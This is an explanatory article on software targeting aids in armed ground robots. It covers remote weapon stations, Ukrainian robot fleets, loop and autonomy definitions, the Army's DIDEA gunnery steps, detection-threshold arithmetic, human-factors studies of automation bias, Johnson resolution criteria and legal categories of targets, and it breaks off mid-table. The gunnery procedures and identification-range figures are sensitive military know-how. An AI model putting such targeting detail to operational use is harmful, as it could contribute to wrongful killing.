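# Computer-aided targeting and the human role in armed ground robots

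## Armed ground robots and the five steps from seeing to shooting

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon, usually a machine gun, and that a person drives or supervises from elsewhere. Many now also carry a targeting aid, software that helps find, label, track or aim at a target. In most cases a person still approves the shot. Soldiers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much that person has left to judge once software has found the target and aimed the gun at it. They also disagree about whether targeting aids make wrongful shootings rarer or more common.

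The gun on such a robot sits in a remote weapon station, a powered mount that a gunner aims and fires using cameras and a screen. Armies also fit these stations to crewed vehicles and fixed posts, where the gunner may sit under armour only a metre or two from the gun. The standard American model is CROWS, the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station. *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014) describes it as a stabilised mount with a daytime camera, a thermal camera (which shows heat instead of light), a laser rangefinder and fire-control software, used on more than 20 kinds of vehicle from the Humvee to the M1 Abrams tank. DVIDS's *1-2 Stryker Brigade Combat Team uses CROWS-J to conduct .50 cal* describes armoured-vehicle crews training on a version of CROWS, with dry runs and blanks before live ammunition.

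A robot puts a radio or cable link between the gunner and the gun, which adds delay. Robert Testa, then technical lead of the U.S. Army's remote weapons engineers, told Lopez that people start to notice a lag at around 250 milliseconds and that the team wanted the video delay to be no longer than that. A machine gun that fires ten rounds a second would fire two or three in that time. The team's rule was that if the link broke, the weapon should stop what it was doing and start nothing new.

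### From bomber turrets to Ukraine's robot fleet

In the Second World War, gunners on the American B-29 bomber already aimed turrets from sighting stations elsewhere in the aircraft. Weapons that steer themselves to a target also date from that war. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) starts the American line in May 1943 with Fido, a torpedo that listened for German submarines and homed in on the sound. Armed ground robots developed more slowly. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) records Army plans for armed robotic vehicles of 10 to 15 tons, but in 2007 the Army sent three much smaller machines to Iraq. These were called SWORDS, and each was a tracked robot with a machine gun on top. In November 2013 Army engineers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, ran their first scout gunnery exercise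 with an uncrewed ground vehicle. Ground robots came into use in large numbers only with the war in Ukraine, where Russian drones had made it deadly to carry supplies to the front by truck or on foot.

In April 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the ministry would contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of the year (Military Times, *Ukraine to field 25000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers*, 2026), which he said was twice the number for all of 2025 (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026*, 2026). BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026) and others have since reported this plan as an order already placed. After June, the ministry published a lower count of over 22,000, with more purchases still to come (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start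 of 2026*, 2026). The 2025 total is uncertain. The ministry describes 22,000 as nearly double that total, which implies something above 11,000, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* gives nearly 15,000. The two may be counting different purchases.

Few of these machines shoot. The ministry describes the overwhelming majority as logistics robots, followed by engineering robots and then combat robots. The 16,600 or more missions it reports for June were supply runs and evacuations. The armed robots vary widely. Censor.NET's report *Defence Forces test strike UGVs equipped with two Kalashnikov assault rifles* (2026) describes a turret that several units were testing in combat and that also fits other wheeled and tracked robots. BGR puts the whole fleet, armed and unarmed, at about 550 models from 270 manufacturers, so findings about one Ukrainian robot may not apply to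 others.

### Manual in one function, automatic in another

Lopez defines a teleoperated machine as one whose decisions are all made by a human, over a radio or cable link. An autonomous machine does the work by itself, and a semi-autonomous one is somewhere in between. These terms are confusing when people apply them to a whole robot, because an armed robot does at least four separate jobs: driving, searching, aiming and firing. Its builders can automate any one of these without automating the others.

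According to the National Research Council, the experimental American vehicles of 2004 drove themselves over 93 per cent of the distance at one test site and 96 per cent at an urban one. They were highly autonomous in driving, but that is no measure of autonomy in using a gun. By contrast, an operator drives Ukraine's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, from a tablet, while software searches for targets. BGR reports that the software can either flag anything that moves or look for enemy soldiers. It then tracks what it finds, and a ballistic computer helps with the aim. Makar, who commands a robot company in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda about similar turrets. Once the operator has set a sector, the turret sweeps it without further help, starts tracking when it detects movement or heat, and alerts the operator. A person controls the firing to avoid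 hitting friendly troops.

| | Driving | Searching | Aiming | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWS on a crewed vehicle | Driver on board | Gunner at a screen | Gunner, with a stabilised mount and fire-control software | Gunner |
| Droid TW 12.7 | Remote operator | Software flags movement or soldiers | Software tracks, computer helps with the aim | Remote operator |
| Ukrainian grenade-launcher turret | Remote operator | Operator marks points or a zone | Software sets the barrel's angle | Probably the operator; accounts are ambiguous |

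American policy classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous or autonomous solely by who picks the target. As Work explains the rule, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has chosen the target, or a specific group of targets, before the weapon attacks. It is autonomous if a person only switches it on and the weapon then selects targets that nobody has designated. A semi-autonomous weapon may still use software to search, track and aim.

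The rule is harder to apply than it looks. Makar said that an operator can set the boundaries of a wood for a grenade-launcher turret and that, if infantry are moving there, the turret will "independently engage targets across that zone". If he meant that the turret senses the infantry and opens fire by itself, it is autonomous in the American sense. It seems likelier that he meant only that the turret spreads its grenades over the area once the operator has ordered it to fire. The sensors that Ukrainska Pravda lists for these turrets are compasses, gyroscopes and satellite-navigation antennas, which establish where the turret is and which way it points but could not detect a person.

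Even in 2014, the Army could easily have let its remote weapon stations aim and shoot by themselves, Testa told Lopez. It held back partly because of doctrine and partly because the sensors and processors of the day gave little or no assurance about what the gun would shoot at.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common vocabulary describes the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, chooses a response and acts. With a person in the loop, the system does one task in the sequence and then waits for someone to act before continuing. With a person on the loop, the system can run through the whole sequence by itself while someone watches and can stop it. Work's examples are the Patriot air defence system and the Navy's Aegis, both of which have automatic modes for missile raids too large for human operators to handle. With the person out of the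 loop, nobody supervises the system after switching it on. The American CAPTOR mine of 1979 worked this way. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a torpedo at a hostile one.

A gun with a person in the loop fires only if that person consents, while a gun with a person on the loop fires unless that person vetoes the shot. An operator who looks away therefore prevents a shot under the consent arrangement but allows one under the veto arrangement.

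The loop terms and the autonomy terms do not correspond exactly. A fire-and-forget missile completes its attack without further human help, yet American policy classes it as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target beforehand. People in the American defence establishment have also disagreed about what the policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires. Testa said in 2014 that losing the "man-in-the-loop" was unacceptable under it. Work, who was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, rejects this. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgement and sets up a procedure for senior leaders to approve or refuse new uses of autonomy, but does not require a person in or on the loop. Work's reading is closer to the text, though Testa's describes how the Army's engineers were building guns.

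### The five steps

The U.S. Army's gunnery manuals divide direct fire (fire at a target the gunner can see) into five steps, which crews learn by their initials, DIDEA.

1. Detect: notice that something is there which might be a target.
2. Identify: work out what it is and whose side it is on.
3. Decide: settle whether to shoot, at what first, and with which weapon.
4. Engage: aim and fire.
5. Assess: look at the result, then fire again, stop or move on.

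The Army now also uses the phrase "direct fire kill chain" for the work of a ground crew and has published a circular on it. Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain* quotes the definition, a "deliberate, ongoing series of interconnected tasks, actions, and functions" that applies suitable firepower to "a confirmed threat". Because the threat must be confirmed, identification comes before any firing. One of the circular's stated purposes is to reduce fratricide, the killing or wounding of one's own side by mistake.

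The term "kill chain" is more familiar from air warfare, where the list of steps is longer. The U.S. Air Force's *Winning The Counterland Battle By Enabling Sensor-to-shooter Automation* gives six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An air force may find a missile launcher with one aircraft and bomb it an hour later with another, so pinning down its position (fix) and following it (track) are separate tasks. A gun crew does both more or less in the act of looking, since the people who see the target will also shoot at it. The Army's list is more useful for ground fighting at a few hundred metres, among civilians and friendly troops, because it has a separate "identify" step, which the air list lacks.

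### One engagement by an unaided crew

Crews carried out all five steps themselves long before anyone built targeting aids, and an aid has to beat their performance. "Unaided" here means without software that finds or labels targets. An unaided tank crew still has magnified and thermal sights, a laser rangefinder and a ballistic computer. Suppose the crew of an M1 tank is watching the edge of a village.

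**Detect.** The crew first divides up the ground, using separate sectors, overlapping sectors, or one person for the near ground and another for the far. Craven (2025), an instructor of armoured-vehicle gunners, advises in *Enhancing Combat Effectiveness* a rapid scan for anything irregular, then a slower search wherever something looks wrong. The U.S. Army's *Heavy Machine Gun M2 Series* (2017), whose chapter on finding targets applies well beyond that gun, lists the signs to look for as shapes, colours, heat or movement that seem out of place. Soldiers also learn to ask where they would hide if they were the enemy. Small single targets, targets at the edge of the view, camouflage, fog and tiredness all make the search harder. After some minutes the gunner sees a warm shape beside a wall and calls it out.

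**Identify.** The crew has to classify the shape as friend, foe or noncombatant. Noncombatants include medics, journalists and the wounded. Friendly troops mark themselves with bright panels, chemical lights, infrared strobes and painted symbols, but these do not show up in a thermal sight, which is the same manual's preferred sight for finding and engaging targets, day or night. The crew may therefore have to look again through a different sight to tell whose side the shape is on.

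**Decide.** The orders in force determine how sure the crew must be of a target before firing. Under "weapons hold" the crew may fire only if fired on or ordered to fire. Under "weapons tight" it may fire only at what it has positively identified as enemy. Under "weapons free" it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly, including targets it cannot identify. For tank crews in training, the U.S. Army's *TC 3-20.31-120, Gunnery* (2025) also requires the commander to positively identify the threat before giving the order to fire, even under weapons free. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object in the sights is a lawful target under the orders in force.

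If there are several targets, the crew first engages any that can destroy it and are preparing to, then those that could but are not preparing to, and then the rest. Among equal threats, the machine-gun manual puts near targets before far ones, frontal before flank, and stationary before moving. The crew must also know what is in front of the target and behind it, because gunners are responsible for every round they fire, wherever it ends up.

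To **engage** the target, the commander swings the turret towards it. The gunner puts the crosshairs on it, chooses the cannon or the machine gun, enters the ammunition type into the ballistic computer, measures the distance with the laser and fires. Breaking Defense (2020), which set out this sequence, adds that gunners work the switches by touch so they never have to look away from the sight. A well-trained crew needs only seconds, and the Army has been developing an aid called ATLAS to make the process faster.

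**Assess.** The gunner watches where the round goes and reports it. The commander judges whether the fire had the intended effect, and the crew searches the sector again before reporting it clear.

At least two people have looked at the target by the time the gun fires, and the gunner has usually watched it since it was only a shape. This does not make crews reliable. Work cites an analysis of American operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. The figure covers operations in general, not tank or machine-gun crews in particular, but it shows that unaided humans are not an error-free standard.

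### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections

Any sentry or software that looks for targets can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Suppose a camera watches a treeline, and its software gives a cue whenever it finds a soldier. A cue is a signal that something worth looking at is in a certain place. In this invented example, the software checks the treeline 100 times in one night, and a soldier is there for 10 of those checks.

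| | Soldier there | No soldier there |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Hit: 8 | False alarm: 9 |
| No cue | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 81 |

The hit rate is the share of real soldiers for whom the software gave a cue, here 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of empty checks at which it gave one, here 9 out of 90, or 10 per cent. Judging the software takes both rates, because it could detect every soldier by giving a cue at every check, or avoid all false alarms by never giving one.

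All four counts also depend on how the user defines a target. Flagging a farmer who is walking along the treeline is a hit for software meant to detect movement, such as the Droid's simpler mode, but a false alarm for software meant to find enemy soldiers.

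## Detection: what a machine's cue reveals and what it hides

A targeting aid changes the gunner's job from scanning to checking. The gunner can turn straight to the spot the software cued instead of looking at one place after another.

Psychologists estimate the time a cue saves with a simple model. Suppose a scene contains n objects that could be the target, and the searcher needs T seconds to inspect and dismiss each one. On average the target turns up about halfway through, so the search takes a + nT/2 seconds, where a is the time to confirm the target and respond. A correct cue leaves only one object to inspect, which cuts the total to a + T.

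Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, apply this model to one of their earlier experiments, in which people looked for objects around a room. A perfect cue halved the search from 10 seconds to 5. They calculate that T was about a third of a second and a was 4.6 seconds, so almost all of those 5 seconds went on confirming and responding. A gunner in a hurry can save most of that time by skipping the confirmation, but will then be wrong whenever the cue is wrong.

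Cues help people notice targets and events. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, gave 28 soldiers an automatic detector and found that it improved detection, most of all at night. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) describes a subtler aid used by 25 military students in a simulated drone command centre. An eye tracker followed each student's gaze, and the display cued events that the student had not looked at. The students did better with the cues, although 88 per cent did not notice them. In a similar simulation, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) found that people detected more of the major events when sounds accompanied the visual cues.

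### Setting the threshold

Detection software typically scores each part of the picture by how closely it resembles a target, and produces a cue when the score passes a threshold. With a low threshold, it misses few targets but raises many false alarms, while a high threshold has the opposite effect. As long as some bystanders score higher than some fighters, no setting eliminates both errors.

Suppose a camera watches 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters. The table shows how one targeting aid might perform at three settings. The figures are invented, and the head counts are rounded.

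| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fighters cued | Fighters missed | Bystanders cued | Share of cues that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 15% | 20 | 0 | 147 | 12% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 75% | 0.5% | 15 | 5 | 5 | 75% |

At the medium setting, most of the people the aid marks are not fighters, even though it finds 19 of the 20 fighters and wrongly cues only one bystander in 20. Because there are 980 bystanders, they make up 49 of the 68 people marked.

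Positive predictive value is the share of an aid's cues that are right. It equals hp / (hp + f(1 − p)), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the base rate, the share of people in view who are fighters. The base rate depends on where the aid is used, not on its software. If 200 of 1,000 people in view were fighters, an aid with a 95 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would give 190 true cues and 40 false ones, so 83 per cent of its cues would be right. If only two were fighters, the same aid at the same setting would give about two true cues and 50 false ones. An aid that does well on a firing range, where nearly everything that looks like a target is one, can therefore get most of its cues wrong in a town.

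False alarms probably fall on people the software easily mistakes for fighters, such as a man carrying a long tool, whereas this arithmetic assumes they fall on bystanders at random. Running the same software on such a man again would not clear him, so someone has to check him in another way.

Choosing a detection threshold means deciding whether missed targets or false alarms are worse, which depends on how the operator uses the cues. The U.S. Army has studied this in experiments with gunners who were overloaded with other tasks.

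### One person, a gun and a robot

In the early 2000s the Army was planning an armoured vehicle with a crew of three: a commander, a driver and a gunner. Operating the platoon's ground robot was not the main job of any of them. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often and so seemed the best choice to operate it. But in some runs, the gunner stopped looking for targets in order to deal with the robot.

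*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports the last of three simulator experiments on looking for targets from a vehicle while managing a robot, and summarises the other two. In the first experiment, from 2006, people found fewer targets from the vehicle when they also had a robot to look after, and fewest when they had to drive the robot by remote control.

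The 2007 experiment added aided target recognition, software that marks and labels possible targets and leaves the decision to a person. The aid was simulated and always right. Participants wore a belt that vibrated on the side facing a hostile target. With the aid, they found more hostile targets and did better with the robot and at answering questions over the radio. But they found significantly fewer civilians, for whom the aid gave no cues.

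The most likely explanation, according to Chen and Terrence, is that the cues let people switch more efficiently between the two jobs. Someone who can rely on a buzz has less reason to watch the gunnery screen between cues, and so is less likely to notice anything the aid does not cue. This loss is easy to overlook, since the abstract of the journal version, *Effects of tactile cueing on concurrent performance of military and robotics tasks* (2008), lists the benefits and does not mention the civilians. The loss matters to a gun crew because an unnoticed civilian may be in the line of fire.

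### Two aids, each 60 per cent reliable

No real aid is always right, so the third experiment used imperfect ones. Its 24 participants were university students, with 12 assigned to each of two aids. Each did three 15-minute runs in a simulated vehicle along a route with 10 hostile soldiers and 10 civilians. They had to engage the soldiers and report the civilians while also handling a robot and answering a question every 33 seconds. Each aid again cued only hostile targets, using both vibration and a symbol on the screen.

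One aid was prone to false alarms and the other to misses. Chen and Terrence describe both as 60 per cent reliable, meaning that 60 per cent of each aid's responses, counting both cues and non-cues, were correct.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 2 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 2 | 10 |
| Reliability | 12 of 20, or 60% | 12 of 20, or 60% |
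| Share of cues that are right | 10 of 18, or 56% | 2 of 2, or 100% |

The false-alarm-prone aid cued every hostile soldier, but nearly half its cues were wrong. The miss-prone aid gave only correct cues but missed eight out of ten hostile soldiers. A sensible gunner would check every cue from the false-alarm-prone aid and search constantly when using the miss-prone one, a difference that the 60 per cent figure does not reflect.

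The robot task also varied. In the "watch" runs, the robot drove itself and the participant only monitored its video. In the "scan" runs, the robot drove itself, but the participant also examined still pictures from it and plotted targets on a map. In the "drive" runs, the participant steered the robot with a joystick and plotted targets. The table gives the average percentage of targets found, or of questions answered correctly.

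| | False-alarm-prone: watch | scan | drive | Miss-prone: watch | scan | drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile soldiers seen from the vehicle | 77.5 | 55.1 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Civilians seen from the vehicle | 32.5 | 44.2 | 31.9 | 58.3 | 46.7 | 41.3 |
| Targets seen through the robot | 90.8 | 63.9 | 77.0 | 90.6 | 74.2 | 63.7 |
| Questions answered correctly | 80.2 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 80.5 |

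Averaged over the three robot tasks, people with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66 per cent of the hostile soldiers and 36 per cent of the civilians. With the miss-prone aid, the figures were 55 and 49 per cent. Chen and Terrence report no significant overall difference between the aids on either measure, and with 12 people per aid the gap could be due to chance. The pattern nevertheless resembles the 2007 result, in which more cues led people to find more enemies and fewer civilians.

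Which aid worked better in the experiment depended on the person. Before the runs, participants rated their own ability to concentrate and switch between tasks in a questionnaire. Those who rated themselves highly found more hostile soldiers with the miss-prone aid. They seem to have ignored many cues from the false-alarm-prone one, although following every cue would have led them to all ten soldiers. Those who rated themselves poorly did better with the false-alarm-prone aid because they followed its cues. With the miss-prone aid, they apparently took the absence of a cue to mean that nobody was there. The two groups reported about the same trust in their aids, so asking them how far they trusted the software would not have revealed the difference.

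The statistics support only part of this. Chen and Terrence used an F test, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. In these tests, F must exceed 4.49 to be significant at the usual .05 level. The value for hostile soldiers, 7.358, is well above that, and the value for targets seen through the robot, 4.801, is just above it. They also report F(1,16) = 3.602 for civilians as significant, but it is below the threshold, with a probability of about .08. The evidence that the aid's type affected how well attentive people noticed civilians is therefore only suggestive. Even the significant results come from groups averaging six students each.

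Chen, Drexler and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaissance Mission*, ran a larger test with 64 students and cadets, each operating a single ground robot. Here the aid scanned the area around a checkpoint and listed everyone it found, both enemy and friendly. Overall, it made no significant difference to the share of targets people identified. It seemed to help only those who also had to listen for a call sign on the radio. When the published figures are averaged, this group identified about 90 per cent of the targets with the aid and 82 per cent without it, while people with no radio task identified 86 per cent with it and 89 per cent without. A detection aid may therefore help most when the operator is too busy to search properly, which is also when the operator has the least time to check its cues.

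### Are false alarms worse than misses?

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) found that false alarms did more harm than missed targets. In the study, done for a U.S. Army laboratory, 140 people, who were not necessarily soldiers, searched pictures of grassland for tanks. Software placed a tank icon above some objects. For one group it left some tanks unmarked, and for the other it put icons above houses. A missing icon leaves the searcher no worse off than having no aid, whereas a false one draws the eye to the wrong place. Errors also did more harm when the vehicles were far away.

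The two groups are not as comparable as they look, because the reliability percentage was a hit rate for one and the share of correct cues for the other. In the "25 per cent reliable" condition, the group that got misses had 36 tanks to find, nine of them marked. The group that got false alarms had only nine tanks to find. All nine were marked, but so were 27 houses.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation*, an experiment on alerts for people doing two tasks at once, points the opposite way. It found that a setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task, and concluded that aids prone to misses hurt performance. The results may differ because Monfort and colleagues' participants had one picture to search and no time limit, so they could find an unmarked tank by themselves, while someone busy with a second task may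 never look for one.

These experiments did not score the consequences of each kind of error, which matter when the cue is for a gun. Counting correct answers treats a miss and a false alarm as equal, but a missed fighter may shoot at the crew, and a false alarm may lead to the gun being aimed at a civilian.

### Is an aid below 70 per cent worse than none?

According to a widely repeated rule, an aid that is less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. Chen and Terrence quote this rule, but their experiment could not test it because both their aids were 60 per cent reliable and nobody worked without one.

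The rule comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who collected 35 comparisons of aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had made people significantly better or worse, then fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero, the point of no benefit, at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

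Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know how accurate a warning of aircraft conflicts had to be. They excluded studies without a proper unaided comparison, added newer ones and measured the size of each effect, not only whether it was significant. The line they fitted to 34 comparisons from 12 studies shows zero benefit at a reliability of 0.65. This only weakly supports the earlier estimate, because the confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.72 and reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in benefit.

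Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that no crossing point can be calculated without them. In every comparison that showed harm, people were doing the measured task alongside a more important one. When people had nothing else to do, even aids that were only 67 per cent reliable helped. Monfort and colleagues cite an aid that improved the search even though it missed 70 per cent of targets.

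There is little support, then, for a universal limit at 70 per cent. A single limit would be of doubtful use anyway, because an aid can have high overall reliability and still miss most of its targets. One aid in Rein and colleagues' collection was correct 95 per cent of the time but missed 60 per cent of its targets. Targets were so rare that nearly all its correct responses could come from giving no cue. An army buying an aid would do better to ask for its hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate of targets where it was tested.

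### The arrow that was right five times in six

An aid that clearly helps on average can still do harm when it errs. Warden and colleagues showed this with 56 psychology students, who wore a headset that overlaid images on their view of a room containing 48 toy-brick objects. Each student studied a picture of one object for five seconds, then had to find it. Sometimes the headset pointed the way with a green arrow. At other times it showed the object's position on a small map or kept its picture, the icon, in view.

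For half the students, the cue was wrong on two in every 12 trials (17 per cent). On those trials the target was missing, and the cue led to an object that looked much like it. The right response was to report that the target was not there.

| Aid | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% |
| None | 65% overall | |

The 43 per cent figure for the icon is slightly uncertain. Warden and colleagues also give the share of correct answers as 57 per cent, but they later put the error rate at about 60 per cent, which fits 43 per cent.

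Students with the arrow were faster than anyone else and, when it was right, more accurate. When it was wrong, they nearly always chose the wrong object. Students with the icon were slower than people with no aid because they still had to search, but they could compare each object with the icon's picture, and they caught more errors. Warden and colleagues attribute the failures with the arrow mainly to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite evidence that should have raised doubt.

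Weighting the results by how often the cue was right gives about 76 per cent correct for the arrow and 74 per cent for the icon, both above 65 per cent. A buyer looking only at average accuracy would choose the arrow, which is also much faster, but a gunner might reasonably choose the icon because choosing the wrong object can mean shooting the wrong person.

Students looking for toy bricks differ greatly from soldiers under fire, but Warden and colleagues cite an older experiment in which soldiers used a cue that was 85 per cent reliable. A headset arrow again helped more than a hand-held display when the cue was correct, and did more harm when it marked something that was not a target. Headset cues also made people less likely to notice more dangerous threats that had no cue.

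A more recent test with soldiers is more encouraging. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 active-duty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint. They had to identify each approaching soldier as friend or enemy by his camouflage pattern and report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The aid highlighted the approaching soldier and three or four innocent passers-by at any given time, using either a hard box or a soft glow. Neither style had much effect on how well participants noticed the civilian in the window. With the box, however, they let the approaching soldier come slightly closer before deciding, to an average of 25 metres, compared with 27.7 without an aid.

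The results do not necessarily conflict with those of 2007. These soldiers had no robot to drive and were looking at a single scene, so a cue gave them no reason to look away from it. Missing uncued civilians may be mainly a danger for operators who divide their time between screens, as anyone who must both drive and aim an armed robot does.

### Aids in the field

American soldiers had little experience of such aids outside trials when most of this research appeared, and that was still true in 2025. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes soldiers searching video from small drones by eye for long periods. Mathew Wilson, who led the Army's programme to automate that search, said that aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded". Later that year Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, said his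 division's aid performed well on single targets and would next have to deal with several at once, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site. His troops had trained it on old vehicles used for target practice. The base-rate problem hardly arises on a firing range, because there are few other objects near the vehicles that the aid could mistake for targets.

Ukraine has gone further, with aids such as those on the Droid TW 12.7 and Makar's turrets. The usefulness of a movement or heat cue depends on where the robot is. In front of a treeline that civilians left long ago, a warm moving shape is probably a soldier, though possibly a Ukrainian one. In an inhabited village, the same cue would mostly mark residents and their animals.

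A distant person takes up only a few pixels in the camera's image, which gives both the software and the operator less information. A detection range is therefore of little use without the hit rate and false-alarm rate at that range for a stated kind of target. Software may detect movement at a distance where nobody could tell a soldier from a farmer.

*Augmented Target Recognition Display Recommendations* (DSIAC Journal, 2020), by a group that included Army researchers, calls for tests that include both targets without a cue and cues on people who pose no threat. Those are the two cases in which a gunner needs to do something other than follow the aid. The gunner has to check each cue and also keep searching where there is none, and the two tasks compete for the gunner's attention. If each check took five seconds, as in Warden and colleagues' laboratory, the 68 cues in the 1,000-person example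 would take nearly six minutes. Most of that time would be spent on bystanders, and nobody would be looking for the fighter the software had missed during any of it.

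## Identification: from a shape on a screen to a lawful target

People often use "identifying the target" to mean detecting an object, recognising its class (a person rather than a truck, for example), identifying its side, and establishing that attacking it is lawful. Each of these needs different evidence. If a gunner turns to a cue and sees a warm shape beside a wall, a sharper picture helps the gunner recognise a person and often helps to tell which side the person is on, but even a perfect picture of a man with a rifle may not show whether shooting him is lawful.

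Engineers also use the words differently from gunners. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) defines detection as telling an object of possible military interest from its background, recognition as naming its class, such as truck or tank, and identification as naming its model, such as the American M60 tank. In the Army's gunnery steps, identifying a target includes working out whose side it is on.

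During the Cold War, a tank's model was a good clue to its side. Even so, Sanders and Currin (1991), in *Human recognition of infrared images II*, tested separately whether people could name a vehicle and whether they could tell friend from foe. The model has since become a weaker clue, and Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian military research, expected friendly, neutral and enemy forces to increasingly use similar or even identical equipment.

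### How much detail each step needs

In 1958 John Johnson, of the U.S. Army's night-vision laboratory, measured how much detail people needed to make out military targets through a viewing device. His unit was the cycle, one dark bar plus one light bar. He counted how many cycles a viewer could make out across the target's critical dimension, usually its smallest, such as the height of a vehicle or the width of a man.

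*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) reports that half of viewers could detect an object with 1 cycle, see which way it faced with 1.4, recognize it with 4 and identify it with 6.4. A 1990 revision called ACQUIRE, which measures targets in two dimensions, uses 0.75 cycles for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification.

These figures do not cover what a person is carrying. In *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, Adomeit (2012) had 17 people look at thermal images of someone holding one of 13 objects in front of the chest. Adomeit used the results to derive provisional requirements, measured across 0.24 metres: 2.5 cycles to see that the person was carrying something, 3.5 to tell what type of weapon it was or that it was civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object, such as an AK-47, an axe or a shovel.

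Suppose a thermal camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a view 5 degrees across. A cycle needs at least two pixels. The table shows the greatest distance at which the picture could contain the required detail for a man half a metre wide.

| Task | Cycles needed | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a person | 1 | 1,800 m |
| Recognise that it is a person | 4 | 460 m |
| See that the person is carrying something | 2.5 | 350 m |
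| Tell the type of weapon, or that it is civilian equipment | 3.5 | 250 m |
| Name the object | 5 | 180 m |

This hypothetical camera could detect a man at about seven times the distance at which a viewer could tell a rifle from a shovel. Haze, blur and a shaking mount would shorten all the distances.

Half of viewers succeeding is also a low standard for a decision to shoot. In the version of the model that Sjaardema and colleagues trace to 1974, the share of viewers who succeed, given enough time, is

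P = x^E / (1 + x^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7x,

where x is the number of cycles the viewer gets divided by the number needed for 50 per cent success. Halving the distance doubles x to 2 and raises the success rate to 94 per cent. Doubling the distance lowers it to 11 per cent. If Adomeit's figures follow the same curve, the object would have to be within about 90 metres for 94 per cent of viewers to name it.

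The criteria are approximate. In one experiment cited by Sjaardema and colleagues, viewers needed 0.5 cycles to detect a target in a simple scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. In a 2003 test with 12 kinds of tank, viewers needed 7.5 cycles in ordinary pictures and 11.5 in thermal ones, possibly because thermal cameras do not show details such as paint colour.

In *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (2004), Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers call Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed". Johnson's method counts only the finest bars a viewer can make out and ignores how clearly the viewer sees coarser detail. Their new metric takes that into account and predicts performance with modern cameras more accurately.

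Ratches and colleagues note that viewers in the experiments behind the Army's model were told to answer only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. The results therefore do not show how often a hurried viewer would mistake a shovel for a rifle, which is a bigger gap for a gunner.

### The legal categories of person

The basic division in the law of armed conflict is between combatants, whom the other side may attack, and civilians, whom it may not. Henckaerts sets out the main rules in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*. In a war between states, all members of the armed forces are combatants except medical and religious personnel. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Nobody may attack a person recognised as hors de combat, meaning out of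 the fight through capture, surrender, wounds, sickness or unconsciousness.

| Person | May a gunner attack? | What settles it | What a picture can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Yes, unless hors de combat | Membership of the armed forces | Usually a uniform, insignia and equipment |
| Civilian | No | Not belonging to the armed forces | Ordinary clothes, which are only a clue |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, but only for that time | Conduct and its purpose | Perhaps the act, rarely the purpose |
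| Medic | No, unless the medic commits harmful acts outside the medical role | Assignment to medical duties alone, and conduct | Perhaps an emblem |
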